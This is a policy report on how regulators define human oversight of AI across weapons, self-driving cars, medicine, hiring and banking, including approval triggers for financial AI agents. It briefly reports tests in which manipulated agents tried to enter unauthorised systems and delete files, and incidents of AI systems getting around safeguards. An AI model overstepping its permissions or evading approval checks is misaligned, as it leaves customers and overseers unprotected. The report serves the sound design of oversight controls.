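Newer wording may already have replaced the 2023 directive. Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of the same report, adds that a presidential memorandum in early June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. In July, Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) argued for an update and warned that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

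### "Meaningful human control" at the UN

In the UN talks on autonomous weapons, campaigners and many governments prefer the term "meaningful human control". The United States has made "appropriate levels of human judgment" central to its position, according to CNAS (2023), an American think tank.

The difference between judgement and control matters most after somebody has activated the weapon. Suppose a commander releases a weapon over a valley, set to destroy any tank it finds in the next hour. She has plainly used her judgement. But if a school bus enters the valley half an hour later and she can neither see it nor call the weapon back, it is much harder to argue that she has control. People who operate such weapons may not know precisely which target the weapon will strike, or when and where (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026).

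The laws of war require the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. These judgements depend on the particular place and time, which is a strong reason to want human control to continue after an autonomous weapon is activated. But commanders can't always recall an ordinary long-range missile after firing it. "Control" would therefore have to mean something less than a constant ability to intervene, and states have not agreed on what that is.

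Campaigners try to make the term more specific by saying which weapons should not qualify. The coalition Stop Killer Robots wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target humans, and to restrict the rest. Predictability is a helpful test because engineers can partly measure it before anyone uses the weapon.

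The latest round of talks on autonomous weapons ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), states gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026, and 163 states had backed a call for negotiations the month before.

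Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the United States and Russia opposed binding rules. Some delegations also objected to the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses "develop". The UN's disarmament chief called the outcome a "significant achievement", while Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". Both descriptions seem fair. The experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument before the conference, which is progress after more than ten years of talks. But no state has yet accepted a new obligation to keep a human in control.

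### A person in the driving seat who isn't driving

British traffic law generally assumes that a moving car has a driver, and punishes the driver if the car speeds or runs a red light. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which covers self-driving cars, a car travels autonomously only if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the car or the road in order to intervene immediately. A car that is safe only while someone constantly watches it isn't self-driving in law, and the person watching is still its driver. A human on the loop therefore doesn't count under the Act as part of what makes a self-driving car safe.

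Some authorised cars will still need a person, whom the Act calls the user-in-charge, for part of a journey. This person is in the car and in a position to control it, but isn't controlling it because an authorised self-driving feature is switched on.

Suppose she turns on such a feature on the motorway and starts reading a report. If the car then breaks the speed limit, she commits no offence. The company that obtained the car's authorisation, which the Act calls the authorised self-driving entity, answers to the regulator for how the car drives. She keeps the duties that don't concern driving, such as making sure the car has insurance.

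A few miles later, the car approaches roadworks that it can't handle and signals her to take over. The Act calls this a transition demand. The car must keep driving safely while giving her enough time to respond. If she doesn't respond, it must deal with the situation safely, for instance by stopping. But once the time runs out, her protection from prosecution ends, even if she is still reading the report.

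She therefore needs to be fit and qualified to drive and able to notice the signal, but she doesn't need to understand how the car makes its decisions. This divides responsibility more clearly than most rules on AI do. The weak point is the handover, when somebody absorbed in a report has to grasp the speed, traffic and roadworks all at once. The Act doesn't set a number of seconds for this, and the right number surely depends on the road.

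Other journeys will have no user-in-charge. The passenger in a driverless taxi, for example, may be drunk, asleep or a child. For these journeys, the Act gives a licensed operator general responsibility for detecting problems and responding to them, such as when a taxi stops in a tunnel. An organisation then takes on the human's role, and it may employ people in a control room to watch many vehicles at once.

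The Act requires the government to write safety principles that aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The company behind the system or the licensed operator commits a crime if it withholds safety information from the regulator or provides false information. The Act also restricts how companies advertise, so that drivers don't mistake an assistance feature for self-driving.

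Much of this still needs detailed regulations. In June 2025 the government said it would allow small pilots of driverless taxis and bus-like services from spring 2026, and planned to bring the full Act into force in the second half of 2027.

### The five roles compared

| Rule | Who the human is | When she acts | What she must know | What she can change | Who answers for a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
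| FDA test for decision-support software | A health care professional | Before the clinical decision | What the recommendation is based on, including gaps in the data | The whole decision, which is hers | The clinician or manufacturer, under ordinary liability law. The manufacturer also answers to the FDA if the software is a device |
| California's SB 1120 | A licensed professional competent in the clinical issue | Before an insurer denies or modifies care | The doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances | The outcome, since only she can refuse | The insurer, though the refusal names her |
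| US weapons directive | Commanders and operators | Mostly before the attack, and during it if they supervise the weapon | What the weapon will do, what state it is in and how to switch it off | Whether, where and for how long to use it, and whether to stop a supervised weapon | Those who authorise, direct or operate it |
| UK Act, with a user-in-charge | A person in a position to drive | When the car asks, or when she chooses | How to drive, and that the car is asking | Whether the car keeps driving itself | The authorised company, or the user if she ignores the demand for too long |
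| UK Act, without a user-in-charge | A licensed operator and its staff | When a problem arises on the journey | Enough to detect the problem and respond | How the operator responds to the problem | The operator for its oversight, and the authorised company for the driving |

### What the work itself explains

The time available to check the machine explains many of these differences. Medicine, weapons and driving all involve moments when nobody can check the machine before it acts, but regulators have responded differently. The FDA regulates the software instead of relying on the doctor. The UK Act makes a company answer for the driving, rather than the person in the driving seat. The Pentagon keeps an operator as supervisor and, for a gun defending a crewed ship, waives the most senior level of review.

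That waiver is defensible, because the crew might die while waiting for permission, and the gun must still pass realistic tests. But a doctor who hears a sepsis alarm also has very little time to save a life, and there the FDA treats urgency as a reason for more outside scrutiny. Part of the difference is probably that the military needs its defences quickly and tests them itself, whereas a hospital buys software from a company that profits from the sale.

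Whether an action can be undone is a poor guide to whether a human must approve it. California requires a professional to make every insurance refusal, even though an insurer can often reverse a refusal on appeal. The ship's gun doesn't need human approval for each shot, nor does the self-driving car for each turn. For guns and cars, officials examine the design in advance. This suits machines that take thousands of actions a second or two apart, but it depends on officials foreseeing the conditions in which people will use them.

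California can reserve refusals for physicians because the medical profession already has exams, standards and a board that can take away a licence. Banks have no equivalent profession from which to recruit their clerk. The UK can build on the driving licence, but this fits the user-in-charge less well than a medical licence fits a reviewer of medical claims, because a driving test doesn't show that she can look up from a report and take over in time.

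### What legal history explains

Some differences exist only because lawmakers added to rules they already had. Before California wrote any provisions on AI, it allowed only licensed professionals to refuse care on medical-necessity grounds, and a California Assembly analysis lists that rule under existing law. SB 1120 mainly made clear that software couldn't take over the professional's job. Such a strict rule was easy to write because insurers already employed people to do the work.

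History also explains why the FDA treats images differently from other information. According to the FDA's guidance, image software has counted as a device for many years, and Congress kept it in that category when it narrowed the definition in 2016. A radiologist with a mammogram may be better able to check the software than a doctor who reads a plain-language summary of a statistical model, but only the doctor's review can keep the software outside the device rules. The test of independent review therefore defines where the FDA's authority ends and is not a full account of good oversight.

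The weapons directive's scope is even odder, because it excludes mines. A mine can kill someone years after a soldier lays it, and no operator chooses the victim. In any ordinary sense, this involves less human judgement than a supervised gun. But mines have long had their own rules, including a protocol to the same UN convention under which states are now discussing autonomous weapons.

In Britain, driving offences apply to drivers, so Parliament created the legal status of "user-in-charge" for somebody who sits in the driver's seat without driving. Motorists already had to carry insurance, so an Act of 2018 made the insurer pay first when a self-driving car causes an accident and allowed it to recover the money from whoever was at fault. An injured pedestrian can therefore claim without working out whether the user, the manufacturer or a software supplier was to blame.

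## What do differing definitions mean for a company that sells one AI tool to many sectors?

A company that sells software in several industries has to satisfy many of these rules with one product. Suppose it sells an assistant that reads documents, picks out the relevant facts and recommends a decision. A British lender uses it to read payslips and bank statements and recommend whether to grant a loan. An American hospital uses it to read patients' notes and suggest antibiotics, and a Dutch recruiter uses it to read CVs and suggest whom to interview.

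In all three places a person makes the final choice, so the provider could truthfully tell each customer that the assistant has a human in the loop. But the legal effect of that person's involvement differs. At the lender, a reviewer can take the lender's refusals outside the UK's rules on automated decisions. At the hospital, a doctor can help keep the software outside the American rules on medical devices, provided she can check the basis for its suggestions. At the recruiter, a reviewer matters under the GDPR, but however careful she is, the assistant is still covered by the AI Act, which treats recruitment as a high-risk use.

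### What each customer needs from the product

The table assumes the lender wants its reviewer's involvement to count as meaningful. The AI Act's requirements for recruitment don't apply until December 2027, but a provider designing a product now would be unwise to ignore them.

| Part of the product | British lender | American hospital | Dutch recruiter | What the provider can share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
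| Approval screen | Holds each refusal until a reviewer has considered the application | Presents suggestions for a doctor to weigh before she prescribes | Lets a recruiter consider each candidate before a rejection goes out | The queue and buttons, with separate settings |
| Explanation | The facts behind the recommendation, and a version for the applicant | The basis for each suggestion, how the developers tested the software, and what the notes leave out | Enough to interpret the recommendation and notice odd behaviour | The layout and the links to source documents |
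| Log | What the reviewer checked and whether she changed the result | Nothing under the FDA's four criteria, though the hospital may want one | An automatic record of how the system operated | The logging software, with separate fields |
| Override | A way to change the result | None needed, since the doctor can prescribe something else | Ways to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system | The controls |
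| Training material | The system's logic, limits and risks in lending | Its limits with particular patients and drugs | Its limits in hiring, and automation bias | A general course, with separate examples |
| Evidence file | Tests on loan applications | Tests on clinical cases, and reasons why the software isn't a device | Documents showing that it meets the AI Act's requirements | Security tests and a general description |

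The provider can share most of the code across sectors. It could also build one product with several levels of autonomy and let each customer's contract fix the level. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, techUK's response to a 2026 consultation by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system, gives an example from the technology company DXC. DXC's payments agents come in separate types for giving advice, assisting with an action and carrying out the action. techUK argues that such choices work best when developers make them at the design stage. This seems right for approval screens, because turning off an existing pause is much easier than adding one to an agent designed without it.

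Test evidence is much harder to share between sectors. If the provider has tested the assistant on 5,000 payslips, it has learned almost nothing about whether the assistant suggests the right antibiotic. The hospital would need its own tests even if every country and industry adopted the same definition of a human in the loop.

This limits how much a common definition could save. Suppose the provider spends 1,000 hours preparing the assistant for its first hospital: 600 on clinical tests, 250 on connecting it to patient records, and 150 on working out what the oversight rules require and writing the contract. These numbers are invented, but with a split like this, a common definition could save at most 150 hours, and fewer in practice because a lawyer would still have to check that the definition applied.

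### Why building for the strictest customer doesn't work

The provider could build for its most demanding customer and sell that version to everyone, which would work fairly well for the stop button. But if the assistant always waited for a person's approval, the British lender couldn't use its freedom to refuse loans automatically and have staff look only at the cases that applicants contest.

The hospital has a different problem, because an approval screen would not exempt a warning as urgent as a sepsis alarm from the medical device rules. The AI provider would have to leave that feature out or treat it as a medical device, and neither choice is related to what the lender needs.

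A log that stored everything the reviewer saw would be excellent evidence that she had looked at the application, but it would also create another copy of the applicant's bank statements. Data protection law requires organisations to use only the personal data they need. A sensible log might record which documents she opened without copying them.

### How duties pass between provider and customer

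A provider can supply a good approval screen but has little control over how customers use it. techUK suggests that oversight is meaningful only if the responsible person has the skill, time and authority to challenge the output. The provider's training material helps with skill, but only the customer, such as a lender, can give its reviewer enough time and let her overturn a recommendation without penalty.

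The contract therefore needs promises from both sides. The provider might promise to share test results and known weaknesses and to give notice of changes, while the lender promises trained reviewers with a manageable workload. The provider may be the first to notice that the lender has broken its promise, because the provider's log could show that a typical review lasts nine seconds. A good contract would specify who has to check review times and what happens if they are too short.

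Customers can struggle to get what they need from the provider. *Agentic AI and Regulatory Challenges* (2025), from UK Finance, a trade body with about 300 member firms, explains why. A supervisory statement from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, requires firms to check bought-in models to the same standard as their own. But vendors may not want to hand over enough documentation, and a bank may have little bargaining power against a very large technology company.

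Before the current interest in agents, UK Finance (2023) responded to a government white paper by asking for assurance tools and documentation that would work across sectors and respect vendors' intellectual property. With a shared evidence pack of this kind, the provider would not have to answer the same security questions for every customer, but it would still need the separate tests on loans, antibiotics and CVs.

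In the EU, a customer can also become a provider if it rebrands a high-risk system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk, according to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 25*. If the Dutch recruiter sold the assistant to its clients under its own name, it would normally take on the provider's duties, though the wording in activeMind.legal's *Article 25* allows a contract to allocate them differently.

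A customer could easily change the assistant's purpose by accident. Suppose a delivery company buys it to read invoices, and a manager starts giving it CVs and asking whom to interview. The delivery company has probably become the provider of a high-risk system without writing any code. Bluenote Logic's *Responsibilities along the AI value chain* notes that the original provider must then cooperate closely and supply the necessary information. The original provider can hardly do so if it doesn't know about the CVs, so its contract should say plainly what the assistant is for.

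The provider probably didn't develop the language model inside the assistant either. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, divides the supply chain into companies that develop foundation models, those that fine-tune them, those that build them into products, and deployers. Adapting a bought model to read CVs probably wouldn't make the provider legally responsible for the model itself. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that this happens only if the adaptation significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The provider would still be responsible for the assistant as a product.

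techUK's members describe liability as "increasingly unplaceable" because so many companies are involved. This fairly describes the lender's position when it tries to recover its losses from a vendor, which may in turn blame the model's developer. It slightly overstates the problem for the lender's customers, because UK regulators already hold the deployer responsible for its AI.

### What happens when the provider updates the model

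Suppose the provider replaces the assistant's language model with a newer one for all three customers on the same night. The new version makes fewer mistakes on the provider's tests, but it could still leave the lender's applicants worse off.

The old version gave a wrong recommendation on 40 of every 1,000 loan applications, mostly because of blurred scans. The lender's reviewers had learned to distrust these scans and stopped 30 of the 40, so 10 mistakes reached applicants. The new version is wrong on 30, but most of these involve freelancers whose income it misreads from clear documents. The reviewers don't expect this and stop six, so 24 mistakes now reach applicants. These figures are also invented, but they illustrate why a customer can't judge an update by the model's accuracy alone. The reviewers' training, the explanations on their screens and any earlier measurement of how many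 errors they catch may all be out of date.

techUK warns of something similar, which it calls behavioural drift. A model can pass "every health check" and still gradually produce different results from those it gave six months earlier. techUK also contrasts the weeks between updates to leading models with the years it takes to design and adopt governance frameworks. A lender that checks the assistant once a year could easily be checking a version that its staff no longer use.

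The update raises a different legal question for each customer. The lender has to decide whether its earlier validation still applies. The provider has to check that the software still shows the hospital's doctors the real basis for its suggestions. If the provider also turns on a new feature that reads X-rays, the software becomes a medical device.

For the recruiter, the question is whether the update is a "substantial modification". Under the AI Act, this broadly means a change that the provider didn't plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. The provider would have to assess the system again after such a change. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that AI systems change frequently and that the EU's AI Office is developing guidelines on this part of the Act. Until the guidelines appear, a provider that expects to change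 models every few months would do well to describe those changes in its first assessment.

Customers can protect themselves by asking for notice of a new version, a list of what has changed, and time to run their own test cases before switching. They may also want to stay on the old version for a while, but the provider might then have to maintain three versions at once. A security fix also can't wait for three sets of tests.

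None of this helps a customer that doesn't know it is using AI. UK Finance's *FSB Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes AI features inside products that firms didn't buy as AI, and says the firms often have little visibility into them. UK Finance asks the FSB to match its expectations to the information that firms can realistically get. That is reasonable for a tool that tidies up meeting notes, but a lender should perhaps not use a tool that recommends refusing loans if it can't find out when the model changes.

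### What the industry has complained about

The provider could face extra costs because rules differ between sectors or countries, or because a rule is too vague for it to know what to build. The industry has complained a good deal about differences between countries and about vague wording, but much less about differences between sectors.

The clearest complaint about vague wording comes from UK Finance, which reported in its 2025 submission that firms don't know how much human oversight of agentic AI regulators expect, or how and when to provide it. It also asked for a definition of "agentic AI" that works across borders. The request is understandable, since *Mind the Gap* (2026) found no widely adopted, binding legal definition. But such a definition wouldn't help a lender decide how long its reviewer should spend on a file.

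UK Finance also asks regulators not to issue new guidance yet, and to discuss the existing rules with industry instead. Its reason is sound, because regulators who write guidance too early may misunderstand the technology and have to rewrite it. But discussion mainly helps those who take part. A small software company that sells to one lender, one hospital and one recruiter can't easily design an approval screen based on discussions it wasn't part of.

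The submission went to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), through which the CMA, the FCA, the ICO and Ofcom coordinate their work. Its *Call for Views* (2025) had asked businesses, academics and civil society about the practical difficulties of agentic AI. *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) followed in March as a discussion paper, not a statement of policy. The DRCF gives its own working definition of agentic AI but doesn't try to agree a common one for the four regulators.

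The paper is fairly useful on product design. It draws two priorities for providers and deployers from data protection law: logs and explanations that they can give to the people affected, and, for serious decisions, human involvement that can actually change what an agent does. It is less useful on when the law requires a person to be involved. The DRCF describes human supervision as "necessary" where an agent uses personal information and its decisions could have legal or similarly significant effects. A provider might conclude that a reviewer must approve every loan refusal, although UK law had by then allowed automatic refusals with safeguards for nearly two months. The DRCF may have meant "supervision" to include human review after an applicant complains, but a product designer needs to know whether a person must approve each refusal or only review those that applicants challenge.

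Complaints about differences between countries are more concrete. At roundtables the Bank of England held in late 2025, firms said that differences between the UK's approach, American guidance on model risk and the EU's AI Act raised compliance costs, slowed adoption and stopped them from extending uses of AI across borders. In July 2026 UK Finance said its members already faced different definitions of core AI concepts in different jurisdictions. GFMA, a trade body for global financial markets, encouraged the FSB to coordinate with other standard-setters.

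Firms at the roundtables said that negotiations with AI suppliers were slow partly because some suppliers knew the rules for regulated firms less well than others. Several suggested that the Bank could bring financial and technology companies together to agree minimum standards for suppliers, while others expected the market to produce such standards eventually. Agreed standards would help our provider sell to a second lender, but probably not to a hospital.

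Technology companies would know most about selling one tool across sectors, but they have said surprisingly little about differing definitions of human oversight. *Response to Call for Views* (2025), from CCIA, an international trade association of technology and communications firms, asks the DRCF for legal clarity, restraint in the use of regulators' powers and fewer barriers to trade. It warns that safety standards for particular sectors could keep out foreign suppliers, but it doesn't mention differing definitions of human oversight. More than 100 organisations and individuals answered the FSB's 2026 consultation, but the list published by the FSB (2026) includes no large cloud company or leading model developer under its own name. The consortium member who warned about sector-specific definitions is therefore fairly unusual in raising the issue.

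Salesforce, which sells business software to many industries, took part in the DRCF's discussions. In comments published by the DRCF (2026), Salesforce's UK director of government affairs called for an "interoperable framework" to help customers use agents with confidence. He didn't describe any product that the company had to build twice, or what doing so cost.

Neither UK Finance nor the Bank gives a figure for the cost of fragmentation. UK Finance's submission describes an approval for one use of AI that took 18 months, but it would be wrong to attribute that time to differing definitions. UK Finance says it doesn't know the cause, and suggests staff shortages, a lack of skills and regulators' caution as possible reasons. The firms' agreement is decent evidence that the burden exists, but nobody appears to have measured it, and the firms have an interest in lighter rules. A provider could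 start measuring it by recording the hours it spends on each customer's tests, software changes and legal work.

### Why sectors may be right to differ

The three customers' mistakes cause different harms. A patient who takes the wrong antibiotic may become much sicker before anyone notices. A borrower who is wrongly refused can often apply elsewhere or ask the lender to reconsider. A candidate who never gets an interview may not find out why, and somebody else will soon have the job. The reviewers also have different information, since a doctor can examine her patient, while a recruiter may have only the CV that the software has already processed.

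A single definition of human oversight would have to suit all the company's customers. Requiring a qualified person to study the original documents every time might suit a hospital, but it would waste a recruiter's money when the tool was only sorting CVs by language. If the definition required only that a person have a chance to step in, it would be cheap for the recruiter but far too weak for the hospital.

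Businesses seem to accept that oversight duties should vary with how a system is used. The firms that spoke to the DRCF wanted common standards across regulators, but also duties that fit the system's autonomy and the context in which people use it. UK Finance thinks a use's risk and impact should determine how closely a firm tests and monitors it, and that sector-specific guidance on acceptable risk may be valuable later. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the FSB's final guidance also calls for more intensive human oversight in higher-risk uses.

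However, a customer's industry is only a rough guide to the harm the assistant could cause. The hospital might also use it to sort appointment letters, and the lender might use it to freeze the account of someone whose rent is due that day. Oversight rules would often match the potential harm better if they were based on the task rather than the buyer's industry.

Differences between countries are harder to defend in this way. A refused loan does about as much harm in France as in Britain, but British banks have more freedom to automate refusals. Lawmakers can reasonably disagree about how much protection a borrower should have, so these differences are unlikely to disappear.

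For banks that work in several countries, Mondaq's *The FSB’s Sound Practices For Responsible AI Adoption* suggests using the FSB's practices as a common baseline and adding what each jurisdiction requires. Our provider could likewise build one base version of its product and a set of additions for each customer. But the FSB wrote its practices for financial institutions, and no health regulator belongs to the DRCF, so the provider would have to work out the hospital's additions largely by itself.

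## When should an AI agent have to stop and ask a person?

A company that can't have people check everything its agent does can decide in advance which actions need a person's approval. An approval trigger is a condition that requires the agent to stop and ask, such as a payment above £5,000. The company can also block the agent from taking some actions at all. A human is then in the loop only for the actions that need approval.

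Banks already limit what their staff can do without approval. A new cashier might refund a £20 charge on her own, need a manager's approval for £500, and have no key to the vault. For AI agents, the harder part is choosing conditions that catch mistakes without stopping everything else.

### What the agent can't do at all

Suppose a bank uses an agent to answer customers' questions about their savings and to move money when they ask. The agent has to read the customer's accounts and prepare transfers. It doesn't need to read anyone else's accounts or delete records. If the bank never gives it the ability to do those things, nobody has to watch for their misuse.

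The Financial Stability Board's June 2026 draft of *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence*, its guidance for financial firms, recommends giving an agent, and any sub-agents it passes work to, only the minimum access their tasks require. Security engineers call this "least privilege". The draft also suggests keeping agents from acting directly on payment systems, so that a person has to carry out any transfer an agent has prepared. Firms could also restrict an agent's dealings with outside data, systems and other agents until they are confident it can handle them safely.

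An example in the final guidance shows why this matters. *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (Turner, 2026) describes tests at a large life insurer in which people could manipulate AI agents into trying to enter systems the agents weren't authorised to use. One agent tried to delete data files. An approval screen would have helped only if the reviewer had noticed what the request meant. If the access controls work, an agent without permission to delete files can't delete them, even when someone manipulates it.

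But permissions usually cover tools, and the same tool can serve good and bad purposes. An agent that can read balances and send emails can email a balance to the wrong person. The bank could prevent this by removing either permission, but the agent would be much less useful to customers. Some risky actions therefore have to remain possible, and these are the ones that need triggers.

Permissions can also change with circumstances. The FSB's draft mentions access controls that grant or withdraw permissions in real time, based on factors such as a user's behaviour, device and location. For example, a bank might suspend transfers when a customer logs in from an unfamiliar phone. Changing permissions this quickly may be hard. In The Business Times, Pan recalls asking a senior banker whether a bank could adjust an agent's mandate immediately when circumstances shift. The banker called it a difficult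 question that needed more analysis.

### Six possible triggers

Pan suggests judging the remaining actions by their effect on the customer, the value at risk, whether they can be reversed and how much uncertainty there is. He argues that a rejected loan or a large transfer to a new counterparty may need a person's judgement, while assembling documents within tight permissions may not.

The simplest trigger for asking a person is the *amount* of money involved. A payment system can check a transfer against a £5,000 limit without any information about the customer. But harm doesn't always grow with the sum. Moving £12,000 between a customer's own accounts may do her no harm, while a £60 payment the day before her rent is due could leave her overdrawn. Some dangerous actions involve no money, such as changing the address where the bank sends her new card.

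*Irreversibility* is a better guide to harm but harder to define. Nobody can unsend an email, so a strict version of this trigger would stop the agent before every reply. A looser version might let the agent make a payment that the bank can recall in principle, but not once a fraudster has emptied the receiving account. Whether the bank can undo a payment may also depend on what the agent does next.

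A *new counterparty*, such as someone the customer has never paid, is a sensible reason to pause, because a fraudster normally needs the money to go to an unfamiliar account. But a customer who is moving house might pay a solicitor, a removal firm and a landlord for the first time in one week, and all three payments would have to wait. If a fraudster first asks for £1 and a reviewer approves it, the account is no longer new, so this trigger wouldn't catch a later payment of £4,000. It would also have missed the problem in the invoice experiment, where the auditor was an approved recipient but the file contained more than he should have received.

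A trigger for *vulnerable customers* could cover people who are recently bereaved, seriously ill or in debt. The bank often won't know about these problems, so its software has to look for signs. In one of the FSB's examples, a chatbot alerts staff when it detects frustration. This would help an angry customer more than a confused one who thanks the chatbot for an answer she has misunderstood. Waiting for approval can also harm a customer, for instance if she has just lost her job and needs her savings today.

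*Uncertainty* is the natural trigger for software that attaches a confidence score to each output. The FSB's draft gives a low score as one reason for a person to intervene. Suppose the agent must ask whenever its score is below 80%. This works only if the scores match how often the agent is right. Of its past actions with a score of 80%, for example, about 80% should have been right, which the bank can check by counting.

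Even with accurate scores, the agent won't ask about its confident mistakes. The customer who needed her £12,000 for a house deposit in March is an example. Her agent believed she only wanted the best rate, so it had no reason to doubt the two-year account it found. A new version of the model may also score its own work more generously, and the same 80% limit would then send fewer actions to a person.

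Finally, the agent could stop when it *departs from the stated task*. The FSB's draft mentions approval for steps outside the scope a person originally set, as when a customer asks for a better savings rate and the agent starts applying for a credit card. But opening the two-year account was well within the task as the agent understood it. A vague task also makes this trigger nearly useless, because almost nothing falls outside "look after my money". Records of the agent's activity can help reveal departures, as in the FSB's example of an agent that searches databases it doesn't need or opens customer records more widely than its work requires.

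These triggers rely on the agent to very different degrees. A payment system can detect a large sum or an unfamiliar payee by itself. But if the agent has to report its own uncertainty, or judge whether a step belongs to its task, a mistaken agent may never ask. For any action that could do serious harm, the bank should have at least one trigger that separate software can check.

The bank can combine triggers, but how it combines them greatly affects which actions a person reviews. Suppose 1% of actions are payments above £5,000 and 3% involve a new payee. If either condition is enough, the agent will stop and ask on 3% to 4% of its actions. If the bank requires both, the agent will ask on at most 1%, and a £4,900 payment to a new payee will go through without review.

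### What the FSB changed between June and October

The FSB's June draft listed approval among many steps that firms take to oversee generative and agentic AI. It mentioned approval for high-risk actions. For transactions, especially those involving customers' money, it suggested approval or "dual authorisation" (normally approval by two people) above "a certain value", which it left firms to choose.

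The draft also included a broader kind of trigger, which changes the form of oversight instead of stopping a single action. For example, an agent that normally moves savings while a supervisor monitors it might have to ask a person before every transfer if its error rate doubled or a customer requested it.

The FSB published the final guidance on 15 October 2026. CNA reports that the FSB asks firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval, and calls more intensive human oversight critical in higher-risk uses. The FSB said it had strengthened its recommendations on agents because of feedback on the draft, growing interest among firms, and agents' distinct risks and controls. According to Reuters' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026), firms were already using agents in June for fraud detection and customer service. Press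 reports linked regulators' concern to incidents in 2026 in which AI systems got around safeguards.

The draft already mentioned approval at checkpoints, so the change is mostly one of emphasis. Still, asking for clear triggers is useful. A bank that tells its agent to ask before any "high-risk action" leaves the hardest judgement to the agent. If the rule is instead to ask before changing a customer's address, anyone can check the records later to see whether the agent asked.

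The FSB also dropped a comparison between agents and staff. In June it had suggested that firms adapt their human resources controls as they use more agents, treating the agents as "synthetic employees". The final guidance instead tells firms to recognise that agents "do not reason like humans and may interpret pre-defined goals in unexpected ways".

The comparison with employees had some merit. An employee has a name and a manager, and she loses access to the bank's systems when she leaves. Agents need similar arrangements, and the draft separately recommended giving each one its own identifier. But an employee's spending limit also depends on unwritten rules. A cashier who needs approval above £500 knows that making three £400 payments to the same person in one afternoon would defeat the limit's purpose. She would probably also ask her manager about a very strange request for £50. An agent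 could make all of these payments without asking and still obey the £500 limit, so its rules for when to ask have to spell out more than a cashier's would.

An agent can also change faster than an employee. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a warning from the final guidance that agents' actions and capabilities can change over time, especially if they get new tools or prompts. Suppose the bank connects its savings agent to a share-dealing service. A £5,000 limit that was reasonable for transfers between savings accounts now also lets the agent put £4,900 into a single volatile share. The bank should reconsider its triggers every time it adds a tool, which may be much more often than its annual review.

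As Turner explains, the FSB's practices are a flexible framework, not binding international standards, and firms can adapt them to their size, complexity and exposure to AI risks. In the June draft, the FSB said it didn't intend to prescribe one approach. That is fair, since no single payment limit would suit both a small credit union and a global investment bank, but it means each firm decides when its agent has to ask a person.

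### Singapore's guidance on agents at work

Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), had a leading part in the FSB's project through Ho Hern Shin, a deputy managing director at MAS who heads the FSB's workstream on AI (FSB, 2026). According to Pan, MAS's own guidelines on managing AI risk urge financial firms to apply controls in proportion to their exposure to risk and to the scale and nature of their AI use. A bank following this principle would put stricter controls on transfers than on meeting notes, but it would still have to decide which transfers require the AI to stop and ask a person.

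A second MAS document, the Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime Framework, covers what happens while an agent is working. Pan describes it as more detailed guidance on how firms can authorise an agent's actions, record them and escalate them for human review.

Each of these tasks depends on the others. Before the savings agent moves £12,000, there has to be a way to establish that the customer's permission covers the transfer. If the bank doesn't record which permission the agent relied on, a reviewer can't tell whether the agent exceeded it. If the bank keeps complete records but has no rule for escalation, it will find out about a mistake only after the money has moved.

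### How many errors triggers might stop

The bank can roughly estimate how many errors its triggers will help stop. Suppose its agent takes 80,000 actions a day and 0.5% of them, or 400, are wrong. The triggers send 2% of all actions, or 1,600, to reviewers, including 60% of the wrong ones, or 240. If the reviewers catch 70% of those, they stop 168 errors. The other 232 get through, 72 because reviewers approve them by mistake and 160 because nobody reviews them.

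These percentages are invented, but they show some advantages. About 15% of what the reviewers see is wrong, compared with 0.5% if they saw everything, so they have a better reason to pay attention. At two minutes a case, the bank needs about eight reviewers instead of 380. Even at ten minutes a case, it would need only 38.

Reviewing everything can still stop more errors than using triggers. People who reviewed all 80,000 actions would stop more than 168 errors if they caught over 42% of the errors. The volunteers with the best screen in the invoice experiment caught a much larger share than that, while the professional testers of Claude Code caught a much smaller one. The case for triggers therefore depends partly on how badly approval fatigue would affect people who had to review everything.

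The bank might try to improve any part of this system. The table shows what happens if it halves one kind of failure and leaves everything else the same. The last row shows what happens if it simply reviews more:

| Change | Wrong actions sent to review | Errors stopped | Errors that get through |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 240 | 168 | 232 |
| Reviewers miss 15% of the errors they see, not 30% | 240 | 204 | 196 |
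| Triggers miss 20% of wrong actions, not 40% | 320 | 224 | 176 |
| The agent makes 200 errors, not 400 | 120 | 84 | 116 |
| Staff review another 1,600 actions, chosen at random | 243 | 170 | 230 |

Halving the agent's errors helps most, because it reduces both the errors that reviewers miss and those that nobody reviews. Tighter permissions can have a similar effect. If a quarter of the errors came from actions the agent never needed to take, removing its permission to take them would prevent 100 errors a day. If the triggers and reviewers caught the same share of the rest, 174 a day would get through.

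However, a better agent may help less than the table suggests, because the errors it stops making could be the obvious ones that the triggers already flagged. If all 200 avoided errors were of this kind, 172 of the remaining errors would get through instead of 116.

Reviewing more actions at random catches almost no additional errors, because only about one in 490 of the unreviewed actions is wrong. Improving the triggers for review helps more than improving the reviewers, but partly because the triggers had more room to improve.

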